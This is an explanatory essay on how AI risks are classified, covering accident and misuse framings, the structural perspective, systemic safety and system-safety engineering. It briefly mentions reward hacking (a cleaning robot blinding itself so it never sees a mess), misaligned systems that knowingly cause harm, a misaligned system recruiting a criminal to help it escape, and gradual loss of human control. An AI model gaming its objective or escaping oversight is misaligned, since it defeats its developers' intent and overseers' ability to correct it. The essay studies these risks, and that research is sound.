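# Accident, misuse and structural risk from AI, and how they relate to systemic safety research

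## Accidents, misuse and the four areas of machine learning safety

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety aims to keep AI from causing serious harm. Much of it starts from the worry either that an AI system may do something its makers never intended, or that someone may misuse a system that works well. Some harms fit neither description. For example, AI might make personal data so cheap to collect and sell that privacy erodes, even though every system works as designed and nobody obviously abuses one. What should safety researchers work on if AI can cause harm in this way?

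Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, asked policy analysts to study how AI changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how these in turn shape AI. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists technical problems for researchers in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data. One group of these problems, called systemic safety, concerns dangers in the setting around an AI model. The older division of AI risks into accidents and misuse is the background to both papers.

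### Accident risk and misuse risk

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended. The standard example in Zwetsloot and Dafoe is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. Analysts worry more about such failures as engineers build AI into vehicles and energy systems, where a mistake can kill. They also worry because it is hard to foresee how a complex, opaque learning system will fail. People who work on accidents have therefore focused on interpretability, which gives humans some insight into an algorithm's behaviour, and robustness, which keeps a system from failing catastrophically when it encounters errors or new circumstances.

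Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. The essay's main example is the deepfake, a realistic but synthetic photo, video or recording, which someone could use for political disruption or to automate phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Another example is a small drone that recognises its target and carries a bomb to it. The same techniques have legitimate uses, so people who study misuse discuss how to keep them from people who would misuse them, for instance by reviewing AI research before publication.

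Classifying a harm as misuse or an accident suggests a remedy. If a deepfake disrupts an election, the natural response is to change its maker's motives or incentives, or to cut off their access to the tools. If an AI system causes a car crash, the natural response is to wish the engineer had been more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, the harm would have been much less likely if a single agent had acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought work on both misuse and accidents was useful, but argued that each tends to focus only on the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed a "structural perspective" that includes the earlier steps.

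The line between accident and misuse is also less clear than the examples make it seem, especially in cases of negligence. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about existential risk ("x-risk", the risk of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects), one participant placed catastrophes caused by negligence between the two categories. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought such cases were less of a problem, at least where a company has put a product into use, because people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. On this view, calling an event an accident doesn't settle whether anyone is at fault.

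### Where the pair came from

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse as the prevailing approach in the field by 2019. Each category already had its own long document.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective or task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines had made the subject needlessly speculative, and they wanted problems that people could run experiments on. So they sorted accidents by where in the design process something goes wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

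A designer may give the robot the wrong objective. The robot might then knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it never finds a mess (reward hacking, which means meeting a goal as stated while defeating its purpose). A designer may instead know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the office staff about every object. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight. Even with a correct objective, learning can go badly. The robot might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop, so it needs safe exploration. It might also carry habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

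All five problems concern the relationship between a designer and a machine. The scheme can explain why the robot behaves badly in the factory, but it has no category for the sales target that put the robot there too early. Amodei and colleagues limited their scope deliberately. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treated accidents as a separate class of problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 problems with a real case each, and looked in particular for aspects that existing frameworks handle poorly.

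The companion document on misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, which is narrower than the "unethical" use in the 2019 essay. Its 26 authors covered digital attacks such as automated hacking, physical attacks such as drone strikes, and political ones such as targeted propaganda and mass surveillance. They distinguished malicious use from AI safety, which they took to concern unintended harm. The terminology still varied, however. They called algorithmic bias an unintentional form of misuse, and a year later Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed it as accidental.

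Brundage and colleagues excluded harm that arises when actors without malicious aims interact. They gave two examples, competing groups that cut back on AI safety to get ahead of one another and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. They called such threats real, important and urgent, but beyond their scope. The gap that Dafoe, one of the co-authors, wrote about with Zwetsloot in 2019 had therefore already been noted in the misuse literature.

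Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, also lists misuse, accidents and "harmful societal effects" on its undated page *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The page links technical research to accidents and leaves society's preparedness to strategy and policy work. When the accident paper appeared, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it on Open Philanthropy's behalf in a note of the same title, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as a guide to the research the organisation most wanted to fund.

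Classifications of AI risk still include accidents and misuse, usually alongside other categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks here are those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, such as the loss of jobs. The word "systemic" has a different meaning in the 2021 agenda's "systemic safety", and a third in the European Union's AI Act, where it refers to the danger of large-scale harm.

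*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, keeps misuse as a category but splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) A system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and makes a mistake when it does not know that harm will follow, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. The paper separates the two because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should handle most mistakes, whereas a system that acts against its developer's wishes needs something closer to the precautions against a hostile insider. The paper adds structural risks as a fourth area, but leaves both structural risks and mistakes outside its scope.

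### The 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written by Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had also worked on the 2016 accident paper, and Steinhardt on the 2018 misuse report, so the agenda comes from within the accident and misuse research that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to supplement.

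Hendrycks and colleagues defined ML safety research as machine learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term dangers and on rare, extreme ones. To support starting early, they cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety occur early in its development. They also gave the internet as an example. Its designers built it as an academic tool without considering security, and decades of patches have not made up for that.

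The agenda has four areas, and each deals in its own way with hazards, meaning sources of danger with the potential to harm:

- Robustness research helps models withstand hazards, from freak events to deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring research identifies hazards, including malicious users and abilities that a model's makers did not know it had.
- Alignment research reduces hazards in the model itself, by building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
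- Systemic safety research reduces hazards around the model, in the setting where people build and use it.

A footnote in the paper uses a wet floor to illustrate three of the four areas. Systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor faster, and monitoring is like a warning sign that people heed. Robustness is like being young, since a fall does less damage to a young adult than to an old one. The footnote describes alignment only as making systems inherently less hazardous.

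These areas cut across the division between accidents and misuse. Under robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss both an accident risk, in which a self-driving car meets a tilted or half-hidden stop sign, and a case of misuse, in which a criminal rewrites malicious software until a detector misses it. Similarly, a monitoring tool that flags unusual behaviour may catch a user with a novel plan for a cyberattack, or it may catch an unintended fault. A researcher can accept both schemes, because the agenda sorts research by how it addresses a danger, while the division between accidents and misuse sorts harms by the kind of conduct that led to them.

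The 2021 agenda revises and extends the 2016 paper. Its robustness problems and some of its alignment problems continue the earlier ones. It adds a concern with hidden abilities, such as the arithmetic that the language model GPT-3 had learned by 2021 as it grew larger, though nobody had explicitly trained it to do so. It also adds a concern with the setting in which people deploy models. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise describes the 2016 paper as closer to alignment and robustness, and the 2021 agenda as using a wider notion of safety that includes monitoring and systemic effects.

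### Sociotechnical systems

That wider notion rests on an idea from outside AI, the sociotechnical system, which is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and govern it. The term comes from studies of English coal mines in the mid-twentieth century, and engineers now use it loosely. According to SEBoK's *Sociotechnical System (glossary)*, an entry in a reference guide for systems engineers, almost all definitions amount to a system that includes humans and technology.

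Whether an airliner flies safely, for example, depends not only on the machine but also on its manufacturer, the manufacturer's rivals and the inspectors who approve the design. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how Boeing pressured inspectors and made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. An engineer who studied only the aircraft would find the defect but not learn why the company had built it that way or why the inspectors had approved it.

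Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that safety is an emergent property of a sociotechnical system, meaning that it comes from the way many parts interact and no single part has it alone. They took this idea from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around dangerous industries. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter in honour of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of that field, applies the idea to AI. It argues that design choices in a model or algorithm cannot make an AI system safe by themselves, and that a hazard analysis has to include the context of use, the people the system affects and the institutions around it.

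### Two readerships

The 2019 essay and the 2021 agenda are close on this point. They differ partly because they were written to persuade different readers. Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, published the essay in *Lawfare*, which covers law and national security. Nearly 20 governments had adopted national plans for AI by then, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote for the analysts who advise on such plans and can propose regulations or treaties.

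Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers. They called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment and acknowledged that technical fixes have limits, but they kept to problems that their readers could work on with data and experiments. An ML researcher can build a better detector of cyberattacks within a year, but has little influence over the liability law or market pressure discussed in the essay.

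## The structural perspective on AI risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people who analyze AI risk in terms of accidents and misuse focus on the last link in a chain of causes, so they tend to propose remedies that act on that link. These include ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of culpable individuals to deter others. But the chain is often much longer, and policymakers could also intervene at each earlier link.

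Their example of a longer chain was the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war and make it so large. Railway schedules interlocked, so a government had to decide quickly whether to mobilise its whole army or none of it. Many scholars also think the governments were mostly acting defensively and were unsure what the others would do, which made the lack of half-measures especially dangerous. On this interpretation, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

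Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. The example therefore shows how a technology could do harm while working properly, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), a forum post that builds on the essay, uses a less disputed example, the effect of fossil fuels on the climate. A coal-fired power station warms the planet while working as designed, and its customers only want electricity.

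Social scientists distinguish "structure", the environment and incentives people act under, from "agency", what individuals choose to do. The structural perspective takes its name from this distinction and covers how AI and structure affect each other.

### How AI and its surroundings affect each other

The less familiar half of the argument is about AI's effect on structure. AI could change political, social or economic conditions in ways that pressure even competent, well-meaning people to make harmful or risky choices. The essay's leading example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made a state fear losing its hidden missiles, that state would have a reason to strike early in a crisis. AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if neither side used it in the fighting.

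Ordinary markets could change in a similar way. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, so that a company becomes more efficient as it grows, the largest company can undercut its rivals until few remain. If AI makes machines more attractive than workers, employers have a reason to replace their staff. Neither change requires an AI system to malfunction or anyone to misuse it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented these effects as possibilities that other researchers had raised, and did not estimate their size.

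They suggested looking for more effects of this kind by asking whether a technology makes it harder to tell aggressors from defenders, or whether it spreads easily and has both peaceful and harmful uses. An analyst might also check whether it causes misunderstanding between rivals, creates private gains but public harms, or makes a competition appear winner-take-all.

Structure also affects AI. Commercial pressure contributed to the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and military pressure could have similar results. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents, but he thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Better engineering could make such a weapon fail less often, but military leaders would still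 have a reason to deploy it before it was ready.

Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives of every company at once through regulation and liability, although regulators often lack money and expertise. No authority has comparable power over states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that safety is a political as well as a technical challenge, and that the political challenge is hardest to deal with between countries.

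### The one-agent test

Remedies for accidents and misuse usually assume that one agent could have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead assumed that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. A risk is structural if no single person, organisation or system could change it much by behaving differently.

They compared such situations to an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set off the avalanche. To see why, suppose that twenty skiers cross a slope and each independently has a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche. The chance that none of them triggers one is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of an avalanche is about 88%.

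| Change | Calculation | Risk of an avalanche |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9²⁰ | 88% |
| One skier becomes perfectly safe | 1 − 0.9¹⁹ | 86% |
| Ten skiers become perfectly safe | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ | 65% |
| Every skier's chance falls by half | 1 − 0.95²⁰ | 64% |

Eliminating one skier's risk lowers the total risk by only about 1.4 percentage points, before the rounding in the table. Halving every skier's risk, perhaps by closing the steepest part of the slope, lowers the total by 24 points, but perfect training for ten skiers would lower it by almost as much. A remedy therefore does more when it reaches many people, and changing the slope has the advantage of reaching everyone at once.

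The result also depends on how evenly the danger is spread. Suppose instead that one reckless skier has a 50% chance of triggering the avalanche and the other nineteen have a 2% chance each. The total risk is then about 66%, and keeping the reckless skier off the mountain cuts it to 32%, so it makes sense to look for the culprit. The test's result is therefore a matter of degree, and analysts need some idea of how much each actor contributes to the risk before they can apply it.

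Unlike the skiers, real actors also respond to one another. If one AI company holds back a risky product, a rival may release a similar one and take its customers, so the company's restraint would achieve even less than the table suggests. Other companies may instead follow its example, and then its decision would matter a great deal. Clarke and Whittlestone considered the one-agent test essentially the same idea as what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process", roughly one that leads to the same outcome whichever agents carry it out.

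The test also needs a rule about who counts as an agent. If a national legislature counts, many domestic risks fail the test, because a single law could make every company more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe seem to have meant the people and organisations acting within a structure, such as engineers, companies or rival states, since they treated legislation as a way to change the structure.

### A perspective or a category?

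The essay introduced structure as a perspective to use alongside the analysis of accidents and misuse, but its final paragraph refers to "structural risks" as if they were a separate category. Both usages have continued and lead to different claims about the world.

Clarke and Whittlestone argued for treating structure as a perspective on AI risk. They had noticed that people used "structural risk" to mean somewhat different things. This did little harm when someone only wanted to show that technology can be dangerous without malice or incompetence. It mattered more when people tried to estimate how much of the existential risk from AI is structural, or to decide how much effort to spend on structural risk.

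Taking a structural perspective on a risk means examining how incentives make even competent, well-intentioned people more likely to act harmfully. This perspective can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse, so there is no fixed set of structural risks, and it makes no sense to ask what share of the total they make up. Clarke and Whittlestone proposed asking instead how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

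They still found it useful to describe two groups of risks that the perspective brings into view:

- **AI risks with structural causes.** Researchers may release a language model because publication brings them prestige, and someone else may then use it to produce misinformation. In a more speculative example, companies and armies gradually hand control to AI systems because they can't otherwise keep up with their competitors.
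- **"Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI.** Here AI need not be involved in the final harm. For instance, AI might speed up research in biotechnology, and someone might use the resulting techniques in an attack.

These correspond to the two directions of effect in the 2019 essay, and both overlap with accidents and misuse. The misinformation and biotechnology cases involve malice as well as incentives, but everyone involved in the gradual loss of control may be competent and mean well.

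Clarke later doubted that even this much terminology was worthwhile. In the discussion below the post, Clarke wrote that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of the three. One could call a harm structural if it came mostly from incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. Clarke advised simply taking all three causes into account.

That would lose little in the analysis of a single case. But a research organisation that must divide its work among teams, or a regulator that must list risks, may still want a category, and several authors have proposed one.

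### Three ways to define the category

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on European AI regulation, listed accident, misuse and structural risks, and cited the 2019 essay for the last. In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, used the one-agent test to define a risk area. They defined structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems and could not have been averted just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

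Their overview adds that no single agent is at fault in such cases. This is a different condition, because someone can be at fault for a harm that would have happened anyway. If three of the twenty skiers ignore a warning sign and each sets off a slide large enough to bury the village, all three are to blame, even though the village would still have been buried if one of them had obeyed the sign.

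Later in the paper, Shah and colleagues also define structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over so long a period that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract them. The time condition is meant to separate structural risks from mistakes, in which a short series of outputs does the damage while the surroundings stay roughly constant.

The two definitions don't always cover the same events. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, uses the crash to illustrate harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. The crash fits the definition based on interaction. Because it unfolded within minutes, it fits the other definition only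 if one counts the years in which traders adopted the algorithms. Conversely, the slow harms that Shah and colleagues list include AI companions that distract people from genuine relationships. Some of those people could prevent the harm to themselves by changing their behaviour.

These differences matter less for the paper's own purpose, which was to group harms by the kind of remedy they need, not to assign each harm to a single category. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the four areas overlap and leave gaps. A misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it escape, for instance, belongs in several of them.

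Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defined structural risks more broadly, as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. Kilian then sorted them by what comes first:

- **Antecedent structural causes:** a social condition makes AI more dangerous. Software developers have a strong norm of sharing their work, for example, and this could spread a powerful model before anyone understands its flaws.
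- **Antecedent AI system causes:** an AI system changes society. Kilian's main example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which may push users towards more extreme material and so polarise politics.
- **Deleterious feedback loops:** society and AI drive each other on, and the danger grows with each round.

The first two types follow the two proposed by Clarke and Whittlestone, and Kilian added feedback loops because they contribute to escalation. According to Kilian, China's programme to remove barriers between civilian research and its army deepened American distrust and contributed to US restrictions on advanced computer chips. The restrictions in turn created a black market and led China to speed up its own chip production, so each government could describe its latest move as a response to the other's.

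The avalanche analogy leaves out feedback loops, because its slope stays the same however many people cross it. When companies or states compete, each action can make the next more dangerous. But the three types are hard to keep apart. Kilian wrote that all structural risks involve feedback loops, called the ordering of causes a chicken-and-egg problem, and conceded that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective. The typology is probably useful mainly as a reminder to look for feedback loops, since two analysts could easily classify the same arms race differently.

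*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats structure as a property of a risk. It describes risks along seven dimensions, including intent, whether one agent or several are involved, and whether the path from cause to harm is linear. A malicious user who gets a model's help to make a chemical weapon follows a linear path. On a non-linear path, small events interact and spread, as when a minor disruption sets off a cascade of failures in a highly optimised supply chain. Chin noted that people often call non-linear risks structural.

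An advantage of this scheme is that a harm can be both accidental and structural, because intent and linearity are separate questions. The scheme also departs from the 2019 essay, which was about incentives. The avalanche in the worked example involves no feedback or cascade among the skiers, yet the risk would barely change if one of them stayed at home.

### Negligence and the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected on moral grounds to the older terms "accident" and "misuse". Krueger predicted that companies would deploy AI recklessly and ignore the harm to everyone else, as Krueger expects with any technology that can greatly harm third parties, unless regulation prevents it. Krueger argued that calling the result an accident excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly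 did. "Misuse" suggests that they wanted the harm, but Krueger wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Krueger therefore considered the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change.

Several readers did not think the word "accident" excused anyone. The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes both gave examples. Wentworth associated the word with industrial accidents, in which a painfully obvious risk goes unaddressed. Byrnes pointed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the US president's commission had "accident" in its title, yet its report assigned plenty of blame. There is some support for this view in the technical literature, since Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that accidents may come from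 "poor design". But another participant, Olivier Coutu, reported that people in road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame for a crash. Byrnes allowed that usage may differ between regions or fields.

Byrnes also wanted to keep some such distinction because newcomers often assume that a warning about AI killing everyone must be about a villain who wants that to happen. People who worry about a catastrophe that nobody wanted need a way to say so. But Byrnes agreed with Krueger that accidents and misuse are not the only possibilities. If two countries fought a war with advanced AI on both sides and humanity died in the crossfire, each system might have done what its designers intended, and neither country need have been a "bad actor". Krueger added to the post that the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

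Rohin Shah's reply was more awkward for the structural perspective, because it turned Krueger's charge against the word "structural", which to Shah suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point about rhetoric, but worried that if people talk only about blame, they may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

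Lawyers have a finer scale for blame. Krueger's post includes a slide on legal notions of culpability, and a comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists the grades. Applied to a company whose medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, they would run as follows:

- **Intent:** the company wants patients to come to harm.
- **Oblique intent:** it knows that harm will follow as a side effect of something else it wants, such as an early launch.
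- **Recklessness:** it knows that there is a chance of harm and launches anyway.
- **Negligence:** it does not know of the danger, but should.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected it to know.

AI researchers who define an accident as behaviour nobody intended apply the word to at least the bottom three grades of the scale. Krueger, who insisted in the discussion that a known side effect is no accident, wanted to reserve the word for something much closer to the last grade. This difference explains much of the disagreement. The scale also suggests an answer to Shah, because it measures what an agent knew and wanted, not what pressures the agent was under. The manager who approves the chatbot may be reckless and may also fear losing the market to a rival, so a court can punish the recklessness while a regulator deals with the competitive pressure.

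*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies philosophical work on injustice to benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI developers compete for the best scores. No single actor created this competition, and well-intentioned researchers sustain it by following the field's norms. The paper still calls the resulting injustices avoidable, a term it takes from the political theorist Maeve McKeown, and cites growing collective efforts to improve the tests. On this account, people can sometimes jointly prevent a harm that has no single culprit, which gives them a reason to act even if none of them deserves punishment.

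Krueger's picture of negligent developers can also be challenged from the other direction. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI organisations may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, because of internal dynamics like those that preceded three major technological disasters. A company could run every test, keep a safety team and follow its own safety policy, and still drift towards failure. The structural cause here is inside the organisation, unlike the markets and rivalries in the 2019 essay. A weakness of the historical method is that three disasters can reveal a common pattern but not how many organisations had the same pattern and avoided disaster.

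### Whether every risk is structural

If Krueger is right that most existential risk from AI is structural, and Clarke and Whittlestone are right that one can analyse any risk structurally, the word "structural" may seem to apply to every AI risk. Kilian adds to this suspicion by classifying the use of AI to design a biological weapon under antecedent AI system causes, though most people would call it misuse, and by stating that most AI risks have structural underpinnings.

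The structural perspective can be applied to any risk and still be useful, because incentives matter more in some cases than in others. For example, they explain much of the danger on a slope with twenty similar skiers, but less on a slope with one reckless skier. The perspective would be empty only if analysts always reached the same answer. They can guard against that by estimating, for each risk, how much a change in incentives would achieve and how much a change in one agent would.

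The result of the one-agent test depends on how one describes the harm, a difficulty that its users rarely mention. A deepfake that disrupts a particular election counts as misuse, because it would not exist if its maker had not created it. But if the harm is described as the general flood of political deepfakes, stopping one of thousands of potential makers changes almost nothing, so the risk looks structural even though every case is misuse.

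The definition from Shah and colleagues partly avoids this, because it also takes into account changes to one system's safety controls. Deepfakes would be a structural risk if their makers could choose among twenty freely available AI models, but not if they all depended on the same model, because its developer could then stop them with better controls. The same behaviour by the same people can therefore become structural, or stop being so, as the market for AI models changes. This makes the definition awkward for classifying harms, but policymakers can use it to judge whether fixing one model would help.

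Treating structural risk as a category rather than a perspective affects what people report as fact. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that AI agents can operate, adopts the division of risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far, and connects them with the large-scale use of agents as imperfect substitutes for human operators. This is a reasonable claim about a category of future, society-wide harms, but it would be a strange one about structural causes in general, because commercial pressure contributed to the 2018 Uber crash.

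*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which has a category called "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", finds misuse and crime particularly prominent in records of actual harm. For structural risks, it relies on the assessments of experts and institutions. This may be because structural harm is still rare, or because incident records usually start from the immediate cause, such as a fraudster or a faulty output. Researchers could count the structural causes of a car crash only if its database entry included the company's deadlines and budget as well as the readings from the car's sensors.

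## Systemic safety as the reduction of hazards around AI models

Engineers who work on chemical plants and aircraft have dealt for decades with causes of accidents such as company deadlines. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika adapted these engineers' concepts to AI, which let researchers describe dangers in a model and in its surroundings in the same terms.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish inherent hazards, or sources of danger, from systemic ones. Inherent hazards are characteristic of the system itself, like the toxic materials in a chemical plant. Systemic hazards come from the wider sociotechnical system, like poor safety culture and bad management. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to a hazard, and vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them. A threat is a hazard with an intent to exploit a vulnerability,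 so a person who misuses AI counts as one hazard among many.

Hendrycks and Mazeika combine these terms in an equation for the risk from a particular hazard:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" in the equation means how severe and how common a hazard is. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

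Of the four areas in the 2021 agenda, robustness research reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment makes the hazards inherent in a model rarer or less severe. The fourth, systemic safety, addresses hazards in the wider system and can reduce the hazards themselves as well as exposure and vulnerability to them. This is a larger role than in the 2021 wet-floor comparison, which likened systemic safety only to a fan that dries the floor.

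Suppose a water company lets an AI agent set the chlorine dose in its supply, and an intruder feeds the agent false sensor readings to make it add too much. Better network security would make such intrusions rarer, which reduces the hazard and is part of systemic safety. A monitor that detects unusual doses and closes a valve would reduce exposure by keeping most of the over-chlorinated water from reaching homes. Robustness research reduces vulnerability, because an agent that can handle false readings would still choose a sensible dose.

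Alignment research would do little against the intruder, because the agent already has the right objective. It would matter if the agent instead had a bad objective, such as minimising the bacteria count whatever the chlorine level. Research that does little against one hazard may therefore be the main defence against another, so the equation applies to one hazard at a time.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and state that the × "merely indicates interaction". It shouldn't be used to calculate risk, because the result depends on how the terms are numbered. Suppose the water company scores each term from 1 to 5 and gives hazard 4, exposure 3 and vulnerability 2, for a product of 24. A new valve cuts exposure to 1, so the product falls by two thirds, to 8. If the company had numbered the same five grades from 0 to 4, the product would have fallen from 6 to 0, as though the valve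 had removed the risk entirely. The equation is more useful as a reminder that there are usually several ways to make a hazard less dangerous.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version, which divides the product by the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. They write that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, this ability might be zero and the risk limitless. The longer version is sensible if it is read to mean only that people can't learn from a catastrophe they don't survive. Taken literally, it would make every unrecoverable catastrophe an equally large risk, however unlikely.

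### Safety as a property of a whole system

One way to make a system safer is to make its parts fail less often. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure this in "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so a success rate of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

Nancy Leveson, the system safety pioneer, holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* discusses a crash that helps to show why. In May 2016, a Tesla on "Autopilot" crashed in Florida when a lorry crossed the road ahead, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the system could not identify a crossing lorry because it was not designed to. They also criticised the design for letting drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Making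 the system a hundred times less likely to fail at its intended job would probably not have prevented the crash.

Leveson holds that the safety of a whole system depends on control. She describes a control structure in which each level constrains the level below and receives information back from it. For AI, legislators and regulators set rules for companies, company leaders give their engineers goals and resources, and engineers and operators supervise the AI system. Reports, test results and complaints should travel back up the hierarchy.

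A controller at any level, whether a person, an organisation or a machine, needs four things: a goal that includes safety, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and an accurate model of it. According to Leveson, accidents often happen because the controller's model doesn't match reality.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection agency found in 2020 that officials had used a system to classify people by risk. It could influence decisions, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and did not account for how a false accusation would affect a family. Many families went deep into debt and had to sell their homes. A more accurate classifier would have led to fewer false accusations,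 but the people still accused would have needed a proper way to contest the decision.

On this view, accidents seldom have a single root cause. Older methods start from a failure and trace a chain of events back to whatever set it off. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that modern systems have feedback loops and many simultaneous causes, so a chain leaves out much of what matters. They think it more useful to ask how various factors contributed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked analysts to look at earlier links in the causal chain, but system safety goes further and stops describing accidents as chains.

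If failures have no single root cause, a project can improve safety without fixing any particular failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that requiring a direct link between a project and a failure would wrongly exclude such work. But this reasoning also makes weak projects easier to justify, since researchers can claim that almost any study of AI helps with some contributing factor. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly guard against this with the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire in which researchers list the direct and diffuse effects of their work separately and describe how it might backfire. However, researchers fill in the sheet themselves, and it is easier to name a factor than to show that a project improves it.

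### Contributing factors

A contributing factor is a condition that makes failure more likely without being its single cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika name about ten, including these:

- Safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs about safety of the people who create a system. Leveson considers this the most important factor to fix.
- The cost of safety features. Designers are more likely to include a feature if it is cheap.
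- Competition and pressure to be productive, which can lead a team to cut corners or ignore troubling signs.
- The judgement of leaders, which covers their awareness and prudence as well as how well their organisation reasons collectively.
- Rules, regulations and social pressure, which often deal with a type of failure after it has happened and encourage safer behaviour.

The others are more mundane. They include a safety team's staff and computing power, regular inspections, and warning systems with few enough false alarms that operators keep responding to them.

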